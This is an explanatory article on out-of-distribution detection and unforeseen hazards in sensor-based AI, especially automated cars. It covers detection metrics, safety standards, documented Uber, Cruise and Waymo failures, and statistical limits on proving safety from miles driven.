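# Out-of-distribution detection and unforeseen hazards in sensor-based AI systems

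## What does "out of distribution" mean for a system that runs on sensors?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, that an input comes from a different source or range than its training data. Other inputs are in distribution (ID). The task is needed because a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, has no built-in way to reject an input. A network that tells cats from dogs will label a photograph of a frog as one or the other, often with high confidence. In a car, a surgical robot or an aircraft, engineers would rather have a warning than a wrong label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the name to 2017, though older work on novelty detection had much the same aim.

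An out-of-distribution warning indicates that an input is unfamiliar. Such an input may be harmless, and familiar inputs can also be deadly.

### From a physical quantity to an action

Suppose a car is driving through a town at dusk towards a pedestrian at the kerb. Light reflected from the pedestrian passes through a camera lens to an image sensor, which measures this physical quantity and produces a sensor reading, a grid of numbers. (A lidar measures distances by timing the echoes of laser pulses.) A neural network converts the grid into features, the numbers it uses to represent the image internally. From the features it computes logits, which are raw scores for each class on its list, and converts them into probabilities. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, in this case "pedestrian". Other software links the detections from successive frames into an object track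 with a position and a velocity. A prediction component extrapolates the track over the next few seconds, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and controllers operate the brakes.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, group these steps into sense, understand, decide and act. Information is lost along the way, and no later step can recover what the sensor did not record. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) notes in its road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 that the scene a car or a human driver perceives is an incomplete, uncertain and possibly wrong projection of the real one.

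Each trained component in the chain also has its own training data, so the same event can be ordinary for one component and unusual for the next. The camera network may reasonably label a person on an electric unicycle "pedestrian". The prediction component then receives a pedestrian track moving at 25 km/h, and its training data may contain no pedestrian that fast. Calling an event "out of distribution" is therefore incomplete without specifying the component and the data. Hodge and colleagues make a related point when they call for detection at several levels, from raw data to the interaction between road users.

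### The training distribution and departures from it

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training examples came from, and how often each occurs. Mathematicians write it as P(X, Y), the probability of each pairing of an input X with its correct label Y. New data can differ from this distribution in two main ways.

Under covariate shift, the input looks different but still has a correct label. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of a label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Fog causes this kind of shift, and so does using the system in a different city. Hodge and colleagues add causes inside the machine, such as a camera that has begun to blur, a worn mounting that lets a sensor vibrate, or a software module that supplies a temperature in Celsius to a system designed for Fahrenheit.

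In semantic shift, the input shows a kind of thing for which the model has no correct label. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a car whose training data came from city streets. It also lists a case that falls between the two kinds of shift, a vehicle with a large bullbar or an unusual trailer. The label "vehicle" still applies, but the training examples don't include that shape.

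The two shifts call for different responses. People usually want the model to keep detecting the pedestrian in fog, but none of its labels is correct for the kangaroo. Yang and colleagues report that most OOD research focuses on semantic shift for this reason, and that rejecting inputs for covariate shift alone remains controversial. They make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps reject any input that deviates from its training data.

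Another kind of change, concept shift, escapes novelty detection entirely. Hodge and colleagues define it as a change in the correct labels for inputs that stay the same. For example, if a road authority gives an existing lane marking a new meaning, images of that marking still look the same as they did in training, so a detector that examines only the input cannot detect the change.

Researchers also distinguish near from far OOD inputs. Near inputs resemble the training classes in content or appearance, while far inputs differ grossly from them. For a network trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians, a child's pedal car is near and a chest X-ray is far. No agreed line separates the two, but near inputs are usually harder to detect and are more likely to appear on a road.

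The outer boundary of a distribution isn't sharp either. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, by increasing factors. A network labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, but only 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. These figures don't show where an image leaves the distribution, so whoever builds the test set has to choose that point.

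### Neighbouring tasks

Several older research fields pursue similar aims under other names. The following table follows the scheme of Yang and colleagues.

| Task | What counts as familiar | What the method should flag | Must it also classify familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | One "normal" condition, such as flawless parts on an assembly line | Any departure, in appearance or in kind | No |
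| Novelty detection | One or more training classes | New kinds of thing, often as material for further learning | No |
| Open-set recognition | Several training classes | Inputs from any other class | Yes |
| OOD detection | The training distribution, usually with several classes | Usually new kinds of thing, sometimes changed appearance | Usually |
| Outlier detection | The majority of a data set already in hand | Members that differ from the rest | No |

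Researchers differ on where these divisions fall. Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem, but with different tests in which open-set researchers split one data set by class, while OOD researchers use a second data set as the unfamiliar material. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, confine open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain. A reader comparing results will learn more from the contents of the test set than from the name of the task.

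The term "semantic anomaly" also needs care. In driving research it often means a scene of familiar objects whose combination or meaning is unusual, such as traffic lights carried on a lorry. Yang and colleagues use it in their survey to mean an object of a new class. The lorry scene contains no new class, and each object in it may be labelled correctly.

### Unusual and dangerous

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not the input that shows it is unusual. There are therefore four cases, depending on whether the input is unusual and whether it shows a hazard.

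| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | A billboard with a design unlike any in the training data | A steel beam hanging off a trailer at windscreen height |
| **Ordinary** | A dry street with light traffic | A parked van, with a child about to step out from behind it |

A perfect OOD detector would separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones (the rows), but a passenger cares whether the situation is dangerous (the columns). The detector would correctly raise an alarm at the billboard and stay silent at the van, because the training data contain thousands of parked vans and no light from the child has reached the camera. A planner that routinely slows down beside parked vans would protect the child whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

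Whether an input is OOD is also separate from whether the model gets it wrong. Guérin and colleagues call an input "out of model scope" when the network's answer to it is incorrect. The network correctly labelled some brightened pictures that were OOD by any reasonable standard, and mislabelled some unaltered test pictures. A detector that rejects the correctly labelled pictures makes the system less available, and one that accepts the mislabelled pictures lets errors through. The group then computed how well a hypothetical perfect OOD detector would catch errors across 27 unfamiliar test sets and two network designs, and concluded that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

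Despite their argument, novelty is still some evidence of error, because networks tend to err more often as inputs move away from the training data. It is also available when nobody knows the right answer. But it is only a proxy for error, and its link to harm is looser still, because a misread object may be irrelevant to the car's path. A misreading can also create a hazard where there was none. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

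### Approved conditions, and what the engineers know

Safety engineering adds two more boundaries. One is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system is approved to run. ISO defines it as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, including conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its sensing capabilities.

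Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate the difference between the ODD and what the model has learned. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign from the few training images that show it. The model can also fail to learn a sign that the data do cover because of how it was trained. Hodge and colleagues count this last case as OOD with respect to the model. Defining OOD by the training data seems clearer, and would make this case an ordinary in-distribution error.

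*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into three kinds of runtime monitor, a component that watches a system while it operates and can trigger a safer response. The test case is software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks operating conditions such as position, weather and lighting against the specification. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data, and an out-of-model-scope monitor searches the network's internal states or outputs for signs of a wrong answer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues note that the ODD and the training distribution could in theory be unrelated, but they draw the training distribution inside the ODD because developers generally collect data to represent conditions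 already specified.

ISO 21448 covers cases where a vehicle causes danger even though no part of it has broken, for instance because its software cannot interpret the scene. The standard sorts driving scenarios by what the engineers know and by how the vehicle behaves.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

This resembles the table of billboards and vans, but both axes are different. "Unknown" means that the engineers have not identified the scenario. Their recordings may still contain it in frames that nobody has examined, and a scenario they know well may be missing from the training data. "Hazardous" means that the scenario causes the vehicle to behave hazardously. Engineers know about the child behind the van, so that scenario belongs in area 2 for a car that drives past too fast and in area 1 for a car that reliably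 slows and stops.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is. Area 3 is difficult to deal with because its scenarios are by definition unknown. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the standard provides no method for measuring the size of the hazardous set, though it suggests ways to estimate the remaining risk. ISO is revising the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, and the revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

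An unknown unknown is a hazard or error that the designers did not list and that the model does not flag as uncertain. Both conditions matter because designers can prepare countermeasures for hazards they have listed, and a system can act cautiously when its model flags uncertainty. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the term more narrowly for wrong labels that a model assigns with high confidence, typically because the training data do not match the cases it later encounters. In open-set recognition, an "unknown unknown" is a class absent from training, whether or not the model makes confident errors on it.

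### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector reduces each input to a novelty score, a single number computed from the network's outputs or features by one of several formulas. Here a higher score means a stranger input. Engineers pick a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm for any score above it. Suppose it produces these scores:

| Inputs | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Ten familiar | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 15 |
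| Ten unfamiliar | 7, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, ten unfamiliar and ten familiar inputs can be paired in 100 ways. If the unfamiliar input scores higher in 91 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.91.

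FPR@95 measures the detector at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With only ten familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, so the threshold has to be 15. Five unfamiliar inputs (7, 10, 12, 13 and 14) then pass without an alarm, which makes the FPR@95 50% even though the detector's AUROC is 0.91. Much of this error comes from one odd familiar input, which scored 15. With the threshold at 11, nine familiar inputs would pass and only two unfamiliar ones.

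Even the 95% figure means that one familiar input in twenty sets off a false alarm. If a camera delivers ten frames a second and the detector judges each frame separately, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average.

"False positive" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Yang and colleagues treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector lets through. The definition of FPR@95 above follows this convention. Guérin and colleagues treat the inputs that a monitor should reject as the positive class, so a false positive is a needless alarm. If unfamiliar inputs are the positive class for the same twenty scores, the detector must raise an alarm at every score from 7 upwards to catch at least 95% of them, and four familiar inputs (8, 9, 11 and 15) also trigger it. The false positive rate is then 40% instead of 50%, and it measures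 needless alarms rather than missed warnings. The AUROC is 0.91 under either convention. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to specify a detector by its false positive rate at a given true positive rate, which is good advice provided the specification also states which class is positive.

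## What went wrong when real systems met situations they could not handle?

An automated car's sensors may fail to record a hazard. If they do record it, the software may not recognise it, may predict its movement wrongly, or may recognise it but give it too little weight. Investigators and manufacturers have documented five cases in enough detail to identify which step failed: a fatal crash with an Uber test car in 2018, a collision with a driverless Cruise taxi in 2023, and three faults in Waymo's driverless taxis.

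### A pedestrian without a stable label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a modified Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit. The car approached at 45 mph (72 km/h), and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A car at that speed covers about 110 metres in that time, and even the hardest braking that Uber's software used outside emergencies would have stopped it in less than half that distance.

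Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The radar first labeled her a "vehicle", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The label then changed several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other", Uber's class for unknown objects.

These label changes spoiled the prediction of Herzberg's path. Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its track so far and from a goal assigned to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along the lane. The software gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as static, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the best evidence of where Herzberg was going, which was her movement across the road.

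Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict their crossing only if it detected them continuously and kept labelling them as pedestrians. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

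WNYC also reports that 1.2 seconds before impact, the software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle moving into the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking while the software checked the hazard, which left about 0.2 seconds to brake. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests and relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

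A novelty detector could have used the changing label as a sign of uncertainty. In a sense, Uber already had a crude detector in the class "other". But the software assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, which is a dangerous assumption about something in the road at night. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes. The company told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

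### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and triggered a manoeuvre to pull out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped again. Cruise described the error in the recall report it filed the following month. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had recorded the woman's legs. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

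Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the door, and it clears the lane for other traffic. But the Cruise car failed to recognize both the kind of collision and the person. Its training data is unlikely to have contained many examples of someone trapped under the car, so a novelty detector might well have given this situation a high novelty score. However, it would probably have scored most collisions highly, and a high score would have helped only if Cruise had programmed the car to stay still when it was unsure what it had hit.

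### Buses and floods that the cars did detect

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. (A recall is the formal correction of a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means a software update or new limits on where they drive.)

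Waymo's cars had long included features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes inferred that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path. The software had recognised the bus correctly, but it then made a wrong prediction and put avoiding obstruction ahead of the requirement to wait. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

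An input detector would probably not have raised an alarm, because a stopped school bus is a familiar input and each of the two features did roughly what its designers intended. Waymo's engineers instead found the fault when they analysed a fleet-wide rise in the rate at which cars passed buses.

The published counts of these incidents differ because they cover different things. Waymo's filing lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, all linked to this fault, while school districts counted every illegal pass. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reported 20 in the Austin district by 1 December, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had nine by then, but their count began in May 2025, and the August release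 cannot explain any incident before August.

Not every later incident had the same cause. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that, according to Waymo, the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle in the Atlanta incident that prompted the first federal inquiry. If so, the car's sensors never received the signal.

On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) attributes this account to the NTSB's preliminary findings. The software referred the uncertain case to a person, as a warning system should, and the mistake was the remote worker's.

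In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the remedy had worked. A query isn't a finding of fault. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. How large a majority is unclear because the total is redacted in the public version of the document, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is consistent with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened in the winter.

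On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Transport Topics gives the city as San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The software therefore had a category for this hazard and applied it correctly, so another alarm would have added no information. The failure was in the decision to keep driving. Waymo says that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping, but it does not explain why. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also risky, and cameras and lidar detect the water's surface but not its depth.

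The same day, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, as an interim measure. NHTSA noted in a letter of 11 May that the final remedy was still in development. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets. The first restrictions therefore seem to have been too narrow.

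### Road works, before and after a remedy

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Waymo reports in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. It attributes all six events to a failure to recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detected closures and responded to them.

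On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone and/or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, which leaves unclear how many of the seven cars had recognised the zone. Elliot Slade, who rode a Waymo through a San Francisco work zone that month, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

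Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. Its first report to NHTSA is dated 17 June and an amended one 2 July, so accounts of the recall can differ by a fortnight. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. The last change was perhaps the most useful, because it doesn't depend on a confident detection. Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

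The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that closed-lane incidents occurred eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Three days before the 9 November incidents, Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

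A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave a different date, saying that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). CBS News places that incident on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The simplest explanation is that there were two separate groups of three cars, and that Waymo counted the first among its eight earlier incidents. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has publicly confirmed this, and one of the accounts may instead have the wrong date.

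In the DMV's second incident, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles conducting a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back from an accident or debris ahead. He recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway.

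On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every market the same day, and the DMV made the order public on 17 November. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy when Waymo filed it.

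The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates the collision behind the recall to 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer and it moved again. As in the Uber crash in Tempe eight years earlier, the software stopped using critical information it had just had, in Tempe because a label changed and here, it seems, because the officer was out of view. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

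### Which of these failures would a novelty detector have caught?

This table sorts the cases by the step that failed. The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts, not on running a detector on the cars' recordings.

| Case | What the car had detected | Failed step | Would a novelty alarm have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A moving object, 5.6 seconds ahead | Recognition, then prediction | Probably, if the alarm had led to braking |
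| Cruise, 2023 | A collision and, briefly, a person's legs | Recognition | Possibly, if the alarm had kept the car still |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | The bus | Prediction, then weighing | No |
| Waymo, flood, April 2026 | The water | Weighing | No |
| Waymo, ramp closures, April 2026 | Not stated | Recognition | Perhaps, if the signs or their layout looked unusual |
| Waymo, coned-off lanes, May 2026 | Not stated for each car | Recognition, weighing or both | Only where recognition failed |

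None of the main cases involved a failure to sense the hazard, but another incident comes close. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to a Waymo statement reported by Blad, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. This is the same danger as in the example of the child behind the parked van. NHTSA is investigating, among other things, how the car was meant to behave near a school at drop-off time, which is a question about caution rather than novelty.

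The traffic break is an example of a semantic anomaly. Police cars and flashing lights are both familiar, so a detector that examines objects one at a time would probably miss the anomaly. Catching it would require a detector that assesses the whole scene, including how the police cars moved.

A system that correctly raises an alarm still needs a suitable response, and stopping is not always suitable. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

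Engineers have known for as long as there have been automated cars that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, roads flood and crews close lanes, so these situations were not all unknown unknowns. Waymo's software had a way to detect flood water, and the construction zones in Phoenix were planned in advance. Under ISO 21448, these scenarios belong largely in area 2 (known and hazardous), although engineers may not have foreseen a particular layout of signs and cones. The NTSB faulted Uber for failing to manage an anticipated risk.

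The school-bus fault comes closer to a true unknown unknown. Waymo's engineers surely had school buses on their list of hazards, but they apparently had not listed the interaction between a new prediction method and an old courtesy feature. The software drove on without flagging any uncertainty. A longer list of strange objects would not have helped much, because nothing in front of the car was strange. The person under the Cruise car may be a similar case.

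### Fewer crashes overall

Despite these failures, Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile driven than human drivers in the same four cities, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. They were also in 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile.

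Raw crash counts can't be compared directly, because companies that run automated cars have had to report scrapes that a private driver would never mention. The researchers took the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and events that weren't real crashes on public roads with the automation on, they had 736. They then judged from the damage, the injuries and the type of impact whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, and 64 of them involved Waymo cars with no human supervisor. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, or about 1.3 such crashes per million miles. A reduction of 68% implies a rate of about 4 per million miles for human drivers.

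The result is strong evidence, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that it generally agrees with Waymo's own research. But it depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report, and applying that judgement removed more than three-quarters of the crashes. Some of the remaining bias probably runs against Waymo, since companies are more likely than private drivers to report every crash that qualifies. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the study supports no conclusion about other companies' cars. Fifty million miles is also little data for judging the rarest kinds of harm.

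Two other limits matter more for the failures described here. The data end in 2024, before the software release that caused the school-bus fault and before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Newer data would not fully solve the problem, because the bus incidents in Waymo's recall and the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 involved no collisions. A car that drives at speed past a road crew without hitting anyone adds no crash to the count, and its miles lower the crash rate.

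A system can therefore have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in situations that most people handle easily. How often people fail in them is uncertain. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes a statement in which Waymo's chief safety officer referred to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers around Austin's school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the raw totals don't show which group is worse. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered and, for freeways, the number of closures.

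## Why does collecting more sensor data not remove unforeseen hazards?

Driving more than the 50 million miles in the IIHS study helps less than one might expect, because the worst events are rare and varied. Some hazards would also stay hidden no matter how much data was recorded, because of what the sensors measure and how engineers use the readings.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and each mile independently carries the same small chance p of one. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n trials produce no event, the event's rate is below about 3/n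 with 95% confidence.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this reasoning to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

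A single death during testing would raise the minimum distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. Injury rates are much easier to test. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate no higher than that.

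When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 50 million more than through March. At that pace, it would have passed the 275-million-mile threshold in early July. But that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

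The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in an email that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Both change often. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics. If each release were assessed only on its own miles, a release that lasted five weeks would have 20 million miles of data, assuming the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in 2026. Even without a death, the upper bound would be 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

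Miles driven with earlier releases are still some evidence about a new one, since much of the software presumably carries over, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement. The release that led to the school-bus recall introduced a fault that driving with earlier releases could not have revealed. The roads that the vehicles drive on also change. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of territory in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

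Supervised driving produces far larger totals. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* cites Tesla's February 2026 statement that owners had driven over 8 billion miles with its driver-assistance system. Those miles can supply training data, but they can't show how often the software would have killed someone on its own, because a human driver could step in.

### How much remains unseen

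The rule of three puts an upper limit on the rate of an event that somebody has already defined. For events that nobody has listed, statisticians use the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next event is of a new type as about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of all events observed so far.

Suppose engineers have logged 10,000 unusual road events and sorted them into types, and 400 types have occurred only once. Even with that much data, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 400/10,000, or 4%. This estimate treats an event removed at random from the log as a stand-in for the next one on the road. In 4% of cases, the removed event is the only one of its type, so the other 9,999 don't include that type.

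The estimate doesn't measure severity, so it would be the same whether the new 4% consisted of strange billboards or of steel beams at windscreen height. It also depends on how the engineers define a type. If they file "animal on the road" as one type, they will have fewer single sightings than if they list every species. Events that nobody noticed are also missing from the log.

Even the chance of meeting a new type of event is hard to estimate when it is very small. Suppose no type appears exactly once in the log, so that the estimate is zero. The true chance might be one in a million or one in a billion, and 10,000 events would almost always look the same in both cases. This thousandfold uncertainty matters a good deal for a car that meets thousands of situations a day. Ohannessian and Mossel prove more generally, in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, that without assumptions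 about the structure of the distribution, no method can reliably estimate the probability of unseen outcomes to within a given percentage of its true value.

### Surprises that rarely repeat

Engineers usually hope to find problems through test driving, fix them, and continue testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used a hypothetical example to show when this approach fails. A car encounters a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. Whether the approach works then depends on how many types of surprise there are.

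| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types seen during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every type seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Good-Turing estimate that the next surprise is new | Near zero | About 99% |

With 100,000 types, driving a billion miles and making about a thousand repairs improves the car by 1%. To see 90% of the types, developers would have to drive about 230 billion miles, which would take a fleet of Waymo's present size over a thousand years. The last row of the table, which applies Good-Turing to Koopman's figures, suggests that a company could find out which situation it is in by counting how many of its surprises have occurred only once.

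Koopman calls the large collection of individually rare events a heavy tail, after the shape of the curve. The number of types of event grows quickly because ordinary things combine. Twenty features of a scene, each present or absent, allow over a million combinations. Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a stop sign with a person's hand on its pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both arrangements.

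Driving may have such a heavy tail, but this is less certain than the argument suggests. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his slide. People in the industry share the impression. Tech Brew (2026), whose interviewees include the head of the driverless-car company May Mobility, describes edge cases (rare or odd situations) as infinite in variety, at least in theory. Counts would be stronger evidence than impressions, but Waymo publishes its crashes in 11 broad categories, which are too coarse for an outsider to apply Good-Turing.

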